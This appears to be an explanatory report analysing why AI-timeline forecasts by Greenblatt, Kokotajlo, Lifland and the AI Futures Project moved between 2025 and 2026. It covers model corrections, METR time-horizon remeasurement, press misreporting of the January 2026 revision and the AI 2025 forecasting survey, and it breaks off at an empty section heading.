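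Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. If time horizons had doubled every 170 days, as Greenblatt assumed, they would have grown from GPT-5's original 138 minutes to 4.8 hours by then. Starting from the 214 minutes that METR later estimated for GPT-5 on its new tasks, they would have reached 7.5 hours. The new tasks therefore explain part of the gap, but progress was also faster than he expected.

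In April 2026 he published Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to "a bit below 30%". In a footnote, he gave 30% to parity, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% to full automation, the point at which firing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

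The second figure is the one to compare with 2025. Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, which cancels the likelihood ratio of 0.53 from the previous August and leaves him about where he started. The first revision was still not a mistake, because he could not have known in August how good the next models would be. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the two moves add up to 0.022, far below the initial uncertainty of 0.19.

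Several models in a row had done better than Greenblatt expected, and he thought companies would use much more computing power for training in 2026. He had also tried AIs on two large programming projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. The tasks suited AI because it could write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passed them.

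Greenblatt said his clearest error concerned easily checked programming tasks that need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. He also saw superexponential growth on these tasks, earlier than his median estimate for when it would matter. This brings him closer to Kokotajlo, although their disagreement had been about 80% reliability on tasks like METR's. Even on the easily checked tasks, Greenblatt still thought the high-reliability horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon.

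The assumption of a large gap between benchmarks and research held up better. The AIs still had poor judgement about what to try and when a result was good, and their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. The setup that had done months of programming made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on a hard AI research problem. Most AI research is either expensive to check or dependent on such judgement. He had also argued that trend-breaking breakthroughs were rare, and did not cite one among his reasons for the reversal.

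Later that month, Greenblatt set out what would move him much further: good evidence that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's April survey was real. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that figure as the benefit of having everyone work four times as fast without AI. If he came to believe it, his median for the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3. His own guess was a factor of 1.55. He converts such a factor *L* into the speed of AI progress roughly as follows:

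speed of progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × *L*^0.55.

The first third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If staff work 1.55 times as fast, AI progress is 1.18 times as fast. If they work 4 times as fast, it is about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress requires them to work about 5.3 times as fast.

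That November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for all of it, the formula would imply that Anthropic's staff were working more than four times as fast, and Greenblatt had said in April that a fourfold speed-up would radically shorten his timelines.

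## What moved the AI Futures Project's dates

Greenblatt moved his forecast mostly because new models did worse, and later better, than he had expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs for a wider mix of reasons, including bugs in their own code, and they have published enough for a reader to separate most of them. A forecast date can change for five reasons.

| Cause | What changes | What it shows about the pace of progress |
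|---|---|---|
| Events | New models, revenue or products differ from what the forecaster expected | Direct evidence that progress was slower or faster than expected |
| Remeasurement | Better tests give new values for AI that already exists | Evidence that the forecaster misjudged past progress, but not that progress has changed speed |
| Model correction | The forecaster fixes a mistake or adds a missing factor | Nothing |
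| Judgement about a parameter | The forecaster changes a guess, such as the time horizon needed to automate coding | Nothing, unless an event prompted the new guess |
| Redefinition | The forecast answers a different question | Nothing |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Slow progress explains only a small part of either change.

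### Medians from 2018 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's median dates for AGI, with the reasons they gave at the time or could later remember. The last row of each table is calculated from its April 2026 statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred later from his 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
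| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred later, after he raised that chance to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded, but he had recently joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than expected |
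| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Mostly the output of the new AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding, new measurements and new estimates |

| Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason or basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He assumed that people interested in AI safety leaned towards early dates |
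| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model, adjusted in case it was wrong |
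| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding, new measurements and new estimates |

Kokotajlo's largest change was from 2050 to 2030, during 2020, but the two dates are answers to different questions. The 2050 date is a guess based on a single probability for 2040, while the 2030 date is for a point of no return that could come before AGI. His forecast probably moved a long way, but not necessarily by 20 years.

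Lifland's largest changes are also hard to interpret because he no longer remembers exactly why he moved his date from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035. Spending time with people who expect AGI soon is not in itself evidence about AI, though they may have had arguments he had not considered.

The reasons for Kokotajlo's 2027 date are clearer. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that when they began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo felt AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. On that view, companies mainly had to train AI on those tasks.

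Both men gave mixed reasons for lengthening their timelines in 2025. In February, Kokotajlo credited the argument about benchmarks and real work, but added that he probably found it convincing because larger initial training runs were bringing smaller gains. In August, he cited "improved timelines models & slightly slower than expected progress in general", as quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025). He did not say how much each contributed.

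Lifland's July revision combined corrections to the model with results from METR's trial of programmers. The trial measured something forecasters had previously had to guess, so it counts as remeasurement rather than evidence that AI had stopped improving.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the April 2025 forecast. It expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long to develop as the other forecasters expected, partly because companies might pursue customers instead of automating their own research. Six months later, it saw OpenAI, xAI and Meta moving towards consumer products and took this as weak evidence for its longer timeline. Anthropic, however, was using its coding agents extensively for its own work.

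### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the criticisms and rejects most of the others.

One dispute was about the curve for the time horizon. The model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave a 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, then

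time for *n* doublings = *t* × (1 − *d*^*n*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds *t* ÷ (1 − *d*). Here that limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after that time, whatever the starting point. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, takes about 16 doublings and 37 months. Reaching the same threshold from 15 nanoseconds takes 52 doublings and 45 months, so an AI with a horizon 60 billion times shorter would be only eight months behind. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

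The AI Futures Project replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so a forecaster who assumes a much lower starting horizon should also assume a much slower first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on *d* and the first doubling time, and nobody knows either well. Lifland later preferred 0.92 to 0.9 for *d* and raised the first doubling time to at least 5.5 months. Those two small changes move the date when the horizon becomes infinite from 45 to 69 months away.

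titotal also questioned whether the horizon would grow faster than exponentially at all, since the recent speed-up might be a blip or a new, steeper exponential. The project agreed that the recent data were weak evidence and relied on a conceptual argument instead. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. The argument does not say when growth will become faster than exponential, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Even so, the project said that it should have given this possibility more than 45%. That change would shorten the timeline, so its corrections did not all point the same way.

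The clearest mistake was in how the model estimated AI's growing contribution to research. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of the two, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. titotal found the problem by running the model backwards, which produced speed-ups below 1 for past years, implying that AI had slowed research down.

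Fixing that bug alone would have made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Combined with fixes for other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and a few of the project's own improvements, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes were not evidence that AI had progressed slowly, since the corrected model would have given later dates in April 2025 too.

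Lifland had expected mistakes in the model, and his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the original outputs of both versions. The corrected result ended up close to 2030. A forecaster who has already allowed for unknown errors should change their forecast less than the model's output changes when someone finds one. But fixing bugs and other flaws can move the model's median by more than two years, so titotal's broader complaint that the model lacked solid support looks stronger. The project's best answer is that people have to make decisions that depend on AGI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

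The project also said that large corrections are normal in this field, citing Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of how AI might automate AI research. Davidson's settings gave a median of about 2040, while updated ones give roughly 2030. The reply to titotal describes this change as fixing an error in the original estimates. In December 2025, however, the AI Futures Project attributed it to computing power and algorithms improving faster than Davidson had expected, which would make it a response to new evidence about progress rather than a correction.

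### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

The first stage forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. It projects METR's time horizon forward using growth in "effective compute", the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI with the methods of a fixed reference date. Effective compute grows when companies use more chips or find better algorithms. The forecaster guesses what horizon would be enough, and the model estimates when effective compute will be high enough to reach that horizon. The model accounts for both slower growth in chips and staff and AI's help with research.

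The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the third from there to superintelligence. The model runs many simulations with different settings. In some, the third stage leads to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

With Lifland's median settings, the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if not. The new model gave December 2031, about five years after the first date and 3.25 years after the second. The table below gives the AI Futures Project's rough breakdown of the five-year difference. Its last column sorts the project's reasons into the five causes.

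| Change | Later by | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted | 0.6 years | Events |
| Other new parameter estimates | 0.4 years | Judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Model correction |
| Computing power and staff will grow more slowly | 1 year | Judgement |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year | Model correction |

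The two-year change had two sources. First, in the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. The benefit should fade, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Second, AI speeds up research less in the new model on the way to full automation. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the bug that titotal found, and the rest comes from replacing the old model's optimistic method.

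Only 0.6 of the five years came from an observed slowdown, and that figure depends on which path from the old model is used for comparison. The project's February grading used a different path and found the horizon slightly ahead of schedule. The 0.6-year figure also excludes the 50% horizon, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The slowdown in chips and staff was a prediction about the years after 2025.

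Lifland's AGI date also moved because he lengthened the gap he expected between full coding automation and AGI. In April 2025, he expected AGI one year after a superhuman coder. By January 2026, he expected it about three years after an Automated Coder. Nobody had observed AI progress beyond full coding automation, so the longer gap could not be a response to a slow 2025. Part of the increase comes from the new definition, since an Automated Coder is a lower bar than a superhuman coder. In the new model, AI's research taste also improves more slowly than the old model implied, an estimate based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

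Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date for an Automated Coder because he worried about unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median, although he intuitively expected coding automation in less than five years. Under his settings, replacing the disputed assumption of faster-than-exponential horizon growth with plain exponential growth would have delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, which is as large as the whole difference between the old and new models.

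Kokotajlo also wrote that he had private information favouring somewhat shorter timelines and expected to shorten his forecast within a few months. By Yudkowsky's rule, he should have raised the probability of an early date at once, although his median did not have to move. He did give more probability to the next year, but also to dates decades away, and he left his median unchanged.

### The reversal of April 2026

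The revision he expected came in April. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It gave four main reasons:

- It had switched to METR's new set of tasks.
- It had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- It had shortened its estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
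- Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The project did not say how much each change contributed, but the doubling formula allows a rough estimate. Suppose the 80% horizon was 1.2 hours in February 2026, about the level of Opus 4.6, and each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the one before.

| Kokotajlo's settings | Doublings needed | Time needed | Date |
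|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year horizon, first doubling in 5.5 months | 12.3 | 44 months | October 2029 |
| Three-year horizon, first doubling in 4 months | 12.3 | 32 months | October 2028 |
| One-year horizon, first doubling in 4 months | 10.7 | 30 months | August 2028 |

The faster doubling accounts for 12 months of the change and the lower requirement for less than three. The calculated dates match Kokotajlo's published ones partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research and any slowdown in chips or staff. But Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, and the project mentioned no change to Lifland's required horizon, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered most.

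The doubling time was shorter partly because of remeasurement. METR's change of tasks had cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. The same cut would reduce Lifland's earlier figure of 5.5 months to 4.5, his new figure. Remeasurement could therefore explain his whole change and most of Kokotajlo's, though the project also cited new models and further analysis of the existing data.

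The new models still mattered because in December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not. Companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and they could not keep expanding it at that rate. When the next models stayed on the fast trend, that slowdown became less likely. He had said beforehand that continued fast growth would shorten his timeline, so he did not choose this evidence after seeing the result.

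Evidence from outside METR's tests pointed the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The project also gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than the project did. Repeating an old prediction adds little evidence, but these researchers became more insistent after 2025 instead of backing down.

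Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess because Opus 4.6 affected the forecast twice. It raised the measured horizon and also led him to conclude that a shorter horizon would be enough. Lowering the requirement is reasonable if the model was more useful than its test results suggested. But if he was reacting to the same abilities that METR had already measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

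Forecasts can also move on reflection alone. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt first said that his median for a superhuman coder was closer to Kokotajlo's. After examining his numbers more carefully, he found that he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He said his views were not very stable on reflection. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder were two years apart, so this instability is large compared with many published revisions.

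### A different question in August 2026

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* was the first to include forecasts from Brendan Halstead, a third member of the project. The AI Futures Project published its next update less than three months later, on 10 November.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
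| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April, and Lifland's was about five months earlier. The project said its timelines had shortened slightly and it was somewhat more confident because it now had estimates based on coding uplift and revenue as well as the time horizon.

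These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from causes such as government intervention. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear about this. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

Assuming that nobody slows AI development down can change a forecast date without any news about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down, and a 20% chance if someone does. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the overall probability is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20%, or 42.5%. Leaving out the possibility of a slowdown raises it to 50%, which brings the median forward to the end of 2028. The effect on the project's own medians was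 probably smaller, since some of its forecasters had already been ignoring slowdowns, but the project did not publish an estimate.

Other changes in August pushed the forecast in different directions. The old code assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research. This would have made the dates too early once AI was doing so, so the project fixed it. The project also began to allow for the time companies need to train new models after improving their algorithms, which lengthened the period between an Automated Coder and superintelligence. A forthcoming evaluation of research taste led Lifland to assume that AI's research taste would improve faster. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

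Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 assumes that governments and companies don't deliberately slow down. It therefore doesn't mean that he saw an even chance of an Automated Coder existing by then, because that probability also depends on how likely a deliberate slowdown is.

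## How the press read the revision of January 2026

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for superintelligence, or for the end of humanity, by several years. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since *AI 2027* came out, and most of that change had happened months earlier.

### From a post to the headlines

The reports combined two statements. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario and that he now said "around 2030". On 30 December, the AI Futures Project published its new model with an interactive website. The team put full coding automation three to five years later than its old model had, and said its views had changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

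The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the November post as Kokotajlo's explanation of the December model, although he had written it weeks before the model came out. Readers would have concluded that the model's dates had moved because AI had slowed down, when they had moved because the model was corrected. The headline of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gave a similar impression, although correcting a model does not give anyone more time.

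The numbers in the Independent's report are also inconsistent. It described a delay of about three years but gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which is more than six years after the scenario's date of December 2027. The three-year figure probably came from the project's announcement, where it was the low end of the range for coding automation alone.

The business magazine Inc gave the most extreme reading. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now forecast superintelligence for 2034. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives eight months after April 2027, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030 in only one of the two endings.

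### The three errors

The AI Futures Project answered with a correction that sorted the mistakes into three kinds and named the outlets that had made each.

| Outlet | Treated 2027 as a confident prediction | Compared the old mode with the new model's output | Took the website's default dates for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
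| The Independent | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| The Washington Post | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The project was lenient with Inc., where Sheridan attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo personally, which looks like the third error as well. The Independent correctly described 2027 as the year the project had thought most likely, but mistakenly compared that year with a different kind of date.

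The third error came from the website's default settings, which were Lifland's and were labelled as his in the top left corner. Lifland expected slower progress than Kokotajlo, the project's best-known member, whose median for AGI was December 2030. A journalist who attributed the default dates to Kokotajlo therefore made his forecast sound later than it was.

The default dates also differed from Lifland's own forecast. With his settings, the model's date for AGI was around mid-2036. His own median was January 2035, a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The model's AGI date is later than the 2034 that newspapers gave for superintelligence, even though superintelligence comes after AGI.

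The two dates probably differ because they are different statistics. One way to get a date from the model is to run it many times with varied settings and take the median result. Another is to run it once with every setting at its median. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run at the median settings gives four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take ten years or more, so the median total is ten years. The correction warned that the two methods sometimes give significantly different dates. Readers of the news reports could not tell which method had produced a date.

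### How far Kokotajlo's forecast moved

The size of the delay depends on which two dates a reader compares. The table follows the project's convention of treating a year without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc's report | End of the world, April 2027 | Superintelligence, 2034 | 7.2 years |
| The Independent's report | Superintelligence in the story, December 2027 | Superintelligence, 2034 | 6.5 years |
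| Old mode with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | AGI, December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old median with his new one | AGI, 2028 | AGI, December 2030 | 2.5 years |

Only the last row compares Kokotajlo's old median for AGI with his new one. The Independent's figures exaggerate the delay by four years. About three and a half of those years come from using the website's date for superintelligence instead of his new median for AGI, and the rest from starting with the story's date instead of his old median. Of the mistaken comparisons, the third row is the closest to fair, and the project attributed a version of it to the Washington Post. It still counts a year that Kokotajlo had added to his median before *AI 2027* came out.

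Kokotajlo had already made and announced most of the real change in 2025, before the press reported it as new. His median had reached the end of 2029 by August and 2030 by November, and it moved by about five months between the November post and the January figure.

They also left out the rest of his forecast. In December he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. The 9% matters to someone deciding how soon to prepare for AGI, but "expert delays timeline" suggests there is less urgency.

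### The dispute over the title

The AI Futures Project conceded that comparing the mode with the median was an easy mistake to make, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added that other readers as well as journalists had struggled to follow how its views had changed.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had already objected in November that a team that called its work *AI 2027* and within months was talking about 2030 should change the branding. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" and argued from the start that its events would not happen by 2027. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he treated the new date as a victory and complained that the United States had built national policy around a flawed timeline.

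Krishnan, like the newspapers, mistakenly compared a mode (2027) with a median (2030). But his objection is a good one against the title, which many people will see without ever reading a footnote. Marcus could fairly say that the forecasters had moved towards his view, but not that 2027 had proved him right, because the year had not yet begun. He did not have enough evidence for his claim about policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario, but that does not show that the government planned around its dates.

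The AI 2027 team replied that they had disclosed the difference from the beginning. In the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of them quoted the first footnote on the scenario's front page, which said the team's medians were "somewhat longer" than the story and the story was something like their mode. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

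The footnote gave no year, however. The same author recalled, without checking, that the front page did not mention Kokotajlo's median of 2028. The detailed forecast that it linked to gave the medians of Lifland and Jurkovic, because they had written it. A careful reader could go through both and still not find the lead author's median. Kokotajlo had posted it on X in February, before the document was published, but few people look for a correction in posts that predate the document.

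His median had moved only late in the project, which gave the team a fair reason not to rewrite the story. But they had about two months to print one more number on the front page, and the late change doesn't explain why they couldn't.

The team later accepted part of this criticism. One member said that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer or moved the story to a later year, and that they had worked mainly on attracting readers because they had expected far fewer. A critic answered that extra disclaimers would not have helped, because a document with so much detail and supporting research looks confident regardless of its footnotes. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine. The critic has a point, since the detail that makes a scenario useful in this way also makes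 it look more certain than its authors are.

The argument for keeping the title works only for two extreme outcomes. If AI has plainly transformed the world by the end of 2027, or is plainly about to, hardly anyone will hold a wrong year against the authors. If AI looks like an ordinary technology by then, a title with 2029 in it would not have saved their reputation for long. The wrong year would do the most damage if AI is advancing fast but the story's main events are still a few years off, an outcome the authors thought quite likely.

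After the January reports, the project added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, published a graph of both men's medians over time and made Kokotajlo's settings the website's default. Its next scenario, published in July 2026, again has a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios reported that it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, stressed that it is a proposal and not a prediction. Someone who knew only the two scenarios' titles could easily conclude that the group had postponed its forecast by 13 years.

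### When "later" is an excuse

A harsher charge is that a forecaster who keeps moving the date can never be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock described the pattern in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on roughly two decades of forecasts by specialists in politics and economics. Experts whose forecasts had failed found various ways to keep the beliefs behind them. One was to say they were just off on timing and the event would still happen.

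Sometimes that is true, and Tetlock did not claim otherwise. He was suspicious because experts applied the defences selectively. Those who had been wrong found many reasons the test had been unfair, while those who had been right seldom asked whether they had only been lucky.

Kokotajlo's position in December sounded like the timing defence. He wrote for the AI Futures Project that he still intuitively expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps taking a year or two longer. Whether this was an excuse depends on what he had committed to beforehand.

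Stated probabilities make the largest difference in judging a forecast. If one forecaster gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gives it 22%, and it does not arrive, both can say they were early. But on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and where lower is better, the first scores 1.62 and the second 0.10. A sceptic who gave it 2% scores less than 0.001. The sceptic's advantage over the second forecaster is real but small, and no later explanation can change it. A forecaster who says only "around 2030, lots of uncertainty" can't be scored at all. Kokotajlo often spoke that way in public, but in December he also published a full distribution.

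Forecast dates should also be compared only for the same milestone. The project replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, so comparing the old date for one with the new date for the other makes the delay look shorter than it was. Its AGI medians are safer to compare, because the project kept reporting them for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

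A forecaster should also say in advance which observations would move the date, and in which direction. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for a shorter timeline, and twofold or less for a longer one. He also said that better data on how AI performance improves with working time could move his forecast a long way in either direction. He did not say how many months any result was worth, which left him some room for choice. But having written this, he would have found it awkward to ignore rapid revenue growth or to count slow growth as evidence for a shorter timeline.

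The project's published history supports its claim to update in both directions. Up to January 2026, it shows Kokotajlo moving his median earlier four times, all by the end of 2022, and later four times, all from February 2025 onwards. He moved it earlier again in April 2026. An unbroken run of moves to later dates is weak evidence of bias, as the arithmetic of medians showed, though a sceptic could point out that this run came during the year in which critics were paying attention. Each of those moves also took him further from the year in his own title, which one would not expect from someone protecting a famous date.

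### Questions to ask about a reported revision

A reader who knows nothing about AI can catch most of the January errors by asking four questions about the two dates in a report.

- Do they come from the same person? In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were four years apart. Neither man had moved his own median that far since April 2025, so swapping one for the other could create a bigger delay than any real one.
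- Do they refer to the same milestone? Lifland expected about three years to pass between an Automated Coder and AGI. A report that begins with coding and ends with AGI, or with superintelligence, can turn that wait into a delay.
- Are they the same statistic? In the invented forecast at the start of this report, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Someone who read about the mode one year and the median the next would see a three-year delay in a forecast that had not changed.
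- Do they rest on the same conditions? The project's medians of August 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down, so a reader can't fairly compare them with a date that allows for government intervention.

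## How forecasting panels and platforms responded

Surveys and forecasting platforms rarely explain their revisions the way Kokotajlo and Greenblatt did. They publish medians, and readers must infer from these whether a missed short-run prediction changed anyone's long-run forecast.

### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year in AI. Epoch AI later analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had come through the AI Digest's monthly newsletter or X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This group was especially likely to expect too much of 2025.

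| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
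| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI's remark that forecasters as a whole should not update much was about this miss alone. Respondents had argued that the test suited reasoning models, that companies were optimising for it, and that scores climb quickly once a benchmark is half solved. The analysis found all three arguments broadly right and the result slightly puzzling, though perhaps just chance. In Epoch AI's own runs, all models combined had solved 87% of the problems, so to score 88%, a single model would have had to solve more than all of them had together.

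The respondents' stated uncertainty is another reason not to make much of it. Some of them gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and for SWE-bench Verified, 87% of those ranges did. Since most of them had already allowed for the result, it shouldn't move their dates far.

Revenue was a surprise, and only 58% of the ranges contained it. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was probably closer to $6.4 billion. But actual growth was about 4.8-fold, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

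The respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The 2025 benchmark results therefore gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's date.

Forecasters can also give late dates because they distrust benchmarks. One example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. One possible reason for distrust is that the tasks in RE-Bench give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas a real AI research project can involve millions of lines of code.

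For a forecaster with this view, revenue should count for more than test scores. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the survey mostly supported him, with revenue as a possible exception. If revenue was an exception, benchmark sceptics had the most reason to shorten their timelines after 2025, because their long timelines depended on AI being less useful than it looked.

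The group could revise its forecasts quickly on a short-run question. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI described this as a slight overreaction, and o3 later scored less than 19% in Epoch's own tests.

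### One forecaster's score sheet

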